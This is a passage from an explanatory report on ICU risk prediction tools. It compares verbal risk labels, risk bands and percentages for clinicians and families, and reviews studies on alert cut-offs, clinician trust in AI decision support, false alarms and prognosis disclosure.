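A trial of two cut-offs would have to be large, because most patients get the same treatment under both. Suppose Stanford wanted to know whether to lower its cut-off from 65 to 60. Patients who never reach 60 would get no alert in either group, and those who reach 65 would get one in both, although sometimes later in the group with the higher cut-off. Any difference in outcomes would come mainly from patients whose scores peak between 60 and 65, roughly 4% of those on Stanford's wards. If an alert reduced escalations among these patients from 25% to 20%, the trial would need about 2,200 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the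 difference. That means around 55,000 admissions, nearly as many as in the CONCERN trial. Detecting an effect on deaths would take many more.

As a cheaper method, Gallo and colleagues suggest changing the cut-off repeatedly and estimating the alert's effect at each value. A hospital could use 65 for a year and then 60, and compare patients just above and just below the cut-off in each period. If the alert still prevented many escalations at 60, the hospital could try 55. It would need many patients near each cut-off, since Stanford's estimate remained imprecise after almost two years on up to four wards.

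## What clinicians and families make of labels and numbers

The coloured icons in the CONCERN trial came without instructions, so any benefit depended on how nurses and doctors interpreted yellow or red. Readers have to interpret verbal labels too. Researchers have measured how much these interpretations vary, and have tested whether a percentage works better with the families of ICU patients.

### What "high risk" means to different readers

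In *The numerical translation of verbal probability expressions by patients and clinicians*, Wiles, Duffy and Neill (2020) asked 57 clinicians and 290 patients to turn seven labels into percentages. The labels described the chance of a major complication of surgery, not of death in the ICU. The table gives the median answer for five of the labels, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Label | Clinicians | Patients |
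|---|---|---|
| Negligible risk | 0% (0–0%) | 5% (1–15%) |
| Low risk | 1% (0–2%) | 10% (3–10%) |
| Moderate risk | 5% (3–10%) | 33% (20–50%) |
| High risk | 15% (10–40%) | 70% (30–90%) |
| Very high risk | 40% (20–50%) | 90% (50–95%) |

The typical patient attached a higher percentage to "moderate risk" than the typical clinician did to "high risk". The clinicians also disagreed with each other. About a quarter of them put "high risk" at 10% or less, another quarter at 40% or more, and answers ranged from 1% to 75%.

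ICU staff might well take "high risk" to mean a higher figure than other people would, because they see more deaths. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, notes that how people read such words can depend on how common the event is. It also reports that most people use a word fairly consistently but differ from one another. A doctor who always means 40% by "high risk" may therefore never notice that a colleague means 10%.

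Developers of risk bands also define "high" inconsistently. It starts above 15% in the Spanish model for cardiac surgery and at 20% in Mannheim. In other systems, the label reflects a patient's rank instead of a probability. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* describes a warning that shows a red "very high risk" icon for patients from the 95th percentile upwards. A nurse can use this icon to decide whom to see first, but not to judge whether a patient is more likely than not to become delirious.

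When doctors choose their own words to describe risk, the wording varies widely. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, surveyed 49 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons in and around London. When telling patients about risk, 57% mostly used words and 35% mostly used numbers. The surgeons listed 84 different expressions, 56 of which were each listed by only one surgeon.

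An official scale can define each risk word, but scales conflict too. Harris and colleagues show that a 20% risk is "very common" on the European Union's scale for drug side effects and "unlikely" on the scale used by the UN's climate panel. Readers also don't reliably follow a scale when they have it in front of them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which giving people the climate panel's conversion table made their readings only slightly more consistent with it. A hospital that defines "high" in a training session should probably expect a similarly small effect.

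### Telling families a prognosis

*A Randomized Trial of Two Methods to Disclose Prognosis* (Lee Char, Evans and colleagues, 2010) tested whether percentages convey a prognosis more clearly than words. The participants were 169 surrogates, the relatives or friends who make decisions for ICU patients too ill to decide for themselves. Each watched a video of a doctor talking to the family of an invented patient. In one version, the doctor called survival "very unlikely" and death "very likely". In the other, the doctor gave a 10% chance of survival and a 90% chance of death. This wording comes from *Randomized! Trial! of Prognotic Disclosure Methods!* (2010), a post on the palliative care blog Pallimed.

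| Average answer (chance of survival) | Heard words | Heard numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the surrogate thought the doctor believed | 16% | 17% |
| What the surrogate believed | 26% | 22% |

Chance could explain both differences. Hearing the number did not narrow the spread of answers about the doctor's view, which had a standard deviation of 22 points after the number and 17 after the words. According to Pallimed, only half of those who heard "10%" gave 10% as the doctor's estimate. Krupa (2010), in *Families' optimism often at odds with physicians' prognoses*, is therefore too generous in reporting that surrogates uniformly understood the doctor's prognosis.

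Surrogates also differed from doctors for reasons other than misunderstanding them. Krupa reports that 45% of surrogates were more optimistic than the doctor and 15% were more pessimistic. Surrogates who trusted doctors less had a larger gap between their own view and what they believed the doctor's view to be.

The trial does not show that every label is as good as a number, because "very unlikely to survive" is much plainer than "high risk" or Pallimed's example, "His prognosis is poor". The surrogates were also judging a stranger in a video, and might have responded differently to news about their own relative.

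Zier, White and colleagues found that surrogates interpreted good prognoses more accurately than bad ones. They gave 80 surrogates 16 statements about a hypothetical patient and asked them to mark what each meant on a scale from 0% to 100% survival. The surrogates read "90% chance of surviving" correctly, but their median reading of "5% chance of surviving" was 15%, and a quarter of them marked 40% or more. According to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, some surrogates interpreted even the grimmest statements as a 95% or better chance of survival.

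In interviews, surrogates explained that they needed to express hope, or that the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about. The second reason can be right for a particular patient, since a mortality score leaves out much of what a family knows, but it cannot be right for most of them. If the doctor's estimates are calibrated, 5% of patients given a 5% chance of survival will survive, regardless of what their families know.

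Zier and colleagues treat this optimism as an obstacle to good decisions. GeriPal disagrees, arguing that hope helps families cope and that attacking it could damage their relationship with the staff. It adds that people can hope for survival while knowing that the patient is dying, and that one mark on a scale cannot record both. On that view, some of the apparent error comes from how the researchers asked.

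The gap also appears with real patients. *Divergent views on prognosis between doctors and surrogate decision makers* reports that 53% of 229 surrogates gave an estimate at least 20 percentage points away from the doctor's. The researchers also asked surrogates to guess the doctor's estimate, so they could distinguish misunderstanding from disbelief. Presenting the number more clearly can correct a misunderstanding, but a different conversation is needed when a family understands the number and doesn't believe it.

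Whether the doctor answers the question directly may matter more than whether the answer uses words or numbers. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, relatives of people with severe lung disease watched one of four filmed answers to "What do you think is most likely to happen?" The answers repeated what real ICU doctors had said in an earlier simulation, where all of them expected the patient to die and believed they had conveyed the risk. Viewers took the indirect answers to be more optimistic. Lee Char's two videos were both direct, which may be why they worked equally well.

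An advantage of numbers over words is that perceived risk may depend less on whether the statement mentions death or survival. In *The effect of prognostic data presentation format on perceived risk*, Chapman, Litton and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 141 ICU surrogates to questionnaires that presented the same risks differently. When the risk was described in words, surrogates saw more risk if the statement mentioned death instead of survival. When it was given as a number, this made no significant difference. The format of the number also mattered, since "1 in 50" seemed riskier than "2%". Chapman and colleagues recommend giving the figure in more than one form.

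### Saying, following and knowing when to follow

Clinicians' trust is harder to measure than families' understanding because "trust" can mean saying that a tool is trustworthy, acting on its output, or acting on its output only when it is right. Patients need doctors to do the last of these, but questionnaires usually measure whether doctors say they trust the tool.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 39 of them from ICUs. Among respondents, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in the ICU. Stated trust was lowest for the kind of patient that ICU mortality scores assess.

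The survey asked about AI in general, and only 22 of the 57 had used it in their clinical work. The answers may reflect how much is at stake more than how well respondents think the tools perform. When the researchers took five prescribers, including doctors, through a case of septic shock, the prescribers were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first fluids, and more open to it for complex ones, such as choosing drugs to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to prove much, but their answers suggest that clinicians can have low trust in AI for the sickest patients and still want help with the hardest decisions.

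*Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* summarises a study by Helman and colleagues in which 23 ICU clinicians helped to design a display for an AI score of patient instability. The clinicians liked seeing scattered data brought together, but did not want to give the score much weight until it had a proven track record.

Surveys done after a tool goes live come closer to showing what people do with it. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, studied a sepsis alert on the general wards of a Philadelphia hospital, five months after it went live. For each of 362 alerts, they sent a questionnaire to the patient's nurse and the responsible provider, usually a doctor. Nurses answered for half of the alerts and providers for 30%.

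| Answer within six hours of the alert | Nurses (180) | Providers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new on checking the patient | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the risk of sepsis | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Providers can find a sepsis alert useless for opposite reasons. Those who already suspected sepsis learned nothing from it, while those who saw no sepsis probably took it for a false alarm. Nurses suspected sepsis less often, so they had more to learn from the alert. An alert that a given cut-off triggers too late to help one clinician can therefore still be useful to another, which matters when a hospital decides who should receive it.

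*Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* reports that 77% of 114 emergency department respondents had a "positive or neutral" view of the usefulness of another sepsis alert. That figure includes people who were indifferent, so it is not comparable with the 42% and 16% who found the Philadelphia alert helpful.

Chen, a critical care doctor, summarises a 2015 study by Guidi and colleagues in which clinicians acted on sepsis warnings even though they doubted the warnings' benefit. They may have done so because of hospital policy or fear of blame. So we can't assume that staff ignore a warning because they say they distrust it, or that they find it credible because they often respond to it.

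Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) directly compared a label with a number in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They asked 51 American cancer doctors to estimate how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then to estimate again after seeing a prediction from a fictitious algorithm. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of the survival time from a published index.

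| What the doctor saw | Example | Change in accurate estimates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Poor prognosis compared with your other patients | +2 (95% interval −11 to 15) |
| Number only | 18 to 24 months | +27 (17 to 38) |
| Both | 30 to 40 months, and a good prognosis | +33 (24 to 43) |

The design made this result likely. The researchers centred each predicted range on the same index they used as the correct answer, so a doctor who copied the number was bound to be accurate, while a doctor given "poor prognosis" had no number to copy. The experiment shows that doctors follow a number when they get one, but because the algorithm was never wrong, it cannot show whether they would have rejected a wrong number.

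More accurate estimates also barely changed decisions. Recommendations for palliative care and for discussing future treatment wishes each rose by about one percentage point. The SUPPORT trial, which studied real patients, had equally disappointing results.

To find out whether doctors follow advice only when it is right, researchers have to include some bad advice. In the experiment described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, ICU doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis, received safe or unsafe AI recommendations, and prescribed fluid and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a simulation in which 38 ICU doctors received AI advice. Risk bands are harder to test this way because a 44% risk of death can be wrong only for a group, whereas an unsafe dose is wrong for an individual patient.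 An experimenter could address this by using old records and deliberately moving some patients into a band that does not fit their data.

Stated trust can even fall while performance improves. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave an average trust rating of 4.95 to a simple points score and 4.65 to an AI display that included figures on its own performance. Perhaps those figures reminded them that the tool makes mistakes. If so, the lower rating reflected better judgement, and a hospital that chose the display its staff trusted most would have made a poor choice.

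### False alarms, flickering labels and disagreement

Staff judge a tool mainly by the cases they see, which can mislead them even when the tool works as promised. If one in ten alerts is correct and the alerts are independent, a nurse who answers ten has a 35% chance of seeing no correct ones. If one in five is correct, the chance falls to 11%. A nurse who sees no correct alerts could reasonably conclude that the system is broken.

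Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms lead to distrust. In 17 interviews by Schwartz and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging the Gap*, hospital clinicians' trust in a deterioration warning depended on how accurate it seemed and how well they understood it. Bedoya's study, in which nurses largely ignored an automated score, is also consistent with this link. Neither study varied only the share of false alarms, so neither shows how many false alarms staff will tolerate.

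When a patient's risk is close to a cut-off, his label can change even though his risk has not. Suppose a man's true risk of death is steady at 39%, in a unit where "high" starts at 40%. His predicted risk is recalculated every four hours and varies around 39% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, because of small changes in measurements. Each prediction then has a 31% chance of reaching 40%. If successive predictions are independent, his label will change between "moderate" and "high" about 2.6 times a day. If the unit reported percentages instead, readers would see values such as 38%, 41% and 39%, and most would recognise that his risk had not really changed.

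The unit could prevent most of this switching by using separate cut-offs for entering and leaving the "high" band. If the label becomes "high" at 42% and returns to "moderate" only below 36%, it changes about once every two and a half days. However, if the man's true risk rises to 41%, the "high" label takes an average of 13 hours to appear, compared with 6 hours under the single cut-off. That delay does little harm if the 40% cut-off was chosen by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of acting, because acting and not acting are almost equally good for a patient so close to it.

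Flicker seems likely to damage trust, though this is conjecture. A nurse who has seen a label change back twice may not react to the third change, which could be real. In practice, predictions made a few hours apart share much of the same data, so labels would change less often than in this example.

The most direct evidence is that clinicians trust a tool less when it disagrees with their own judgement, although this evidence comes from outside the ICU. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their trust in an AI's diagnosis of skin images. The average was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they disagreed. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026) had 15 British clinicians try a tool that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm. More than half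 thought its estimate for the higher-risk of two invented patients was too low.

Doctors who are usually right have good reason to trust a tool less when it contradicts them. But if they discount every warning they disagree with, the tool can't help, because a warning that matches their view changes nothing. A label may also create conflicts that a number would avoid. A doctor who expects the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia to survive may reject the label "high risk", even though a predicted 44% risk of death means she is more likely to live than die.

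### Bands, percentages or both

The strongest argument for bands is speed, because a nurse can spot the patients marked red in a list of thirty at a glance. Some people also find percentages unhelpful. In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, a participant with experience of depression thought "low, medium, and high is more than sufficient" because people "glaze over" at figures, and some family doctors also preferred simple categories. However, these preferences concern GP consultations, and the study did not measure how quickly anyone could choose between patients on a list.

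Supporters of bands also say that bands give staff a shared language. The survey by Wiles and colleagues is a serious objection, because people who use the same words, "high risk", may have quite different risks in mind. A shared language also doesn't require bands. Clinicians who tried the suicide tool, which gives a percentage with no label, thought it could provide one. Oncology staff interviewed for *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool* likewise hoped that a model of six-month mortality would make prognosis discussions more consistent across specialties.

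Numbers are usually popular when researchers ask clinicians what they prefer. Eleven of the 15 clinicians in the suicide study preferred percentages to categories, though they found it hard to say what percentage should cause concern. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, 34 of 80 doctors preferred a numerical scale, 20 a verbal one and 26 a combination. Emergency doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* found an exact figure useful when talking to patients and consultants, and also valued the advice on how to act on it. A band tied to an action supplies that advice, which a percentage alone lacks.

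The other argument for numbers is that they can show uncertainty, though a single figure such as "44%" does not. The regional versions of SAPS 3 gave the woman with pneumonia estimates from 37% to 58%, so displaying only one of them implies too much precision. Adding a range would be more honest, and clinicians consulted for *Development and Usability of ADappt*, which describes a dementia tool, asked for confidence intervals. Families may accept uncertainty better than doctors fear. Most of the 179 ICU surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate decision-makers' perspectives on discussing prognosis in the face of uncertainty* (2009) wanted an estimate even when the doctor could not be sure, though 12% did not.

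People may not use the uncertainty they are shown. In the melanoma study, clinicians responded to whether the AI agreed with them, but apparently not to the confidence it displayed. Their average trust was 6.95 when displayed confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low.

A percentage next to the colour would at least show how far the patient is from the cut-off. The public also seems to want numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that most people in 10 of 12 samples preferred numbers, either alone or with a verbal label. British guidance on medicine leaflets recommends using a term such as "very rarely" only next to its figure (fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients).
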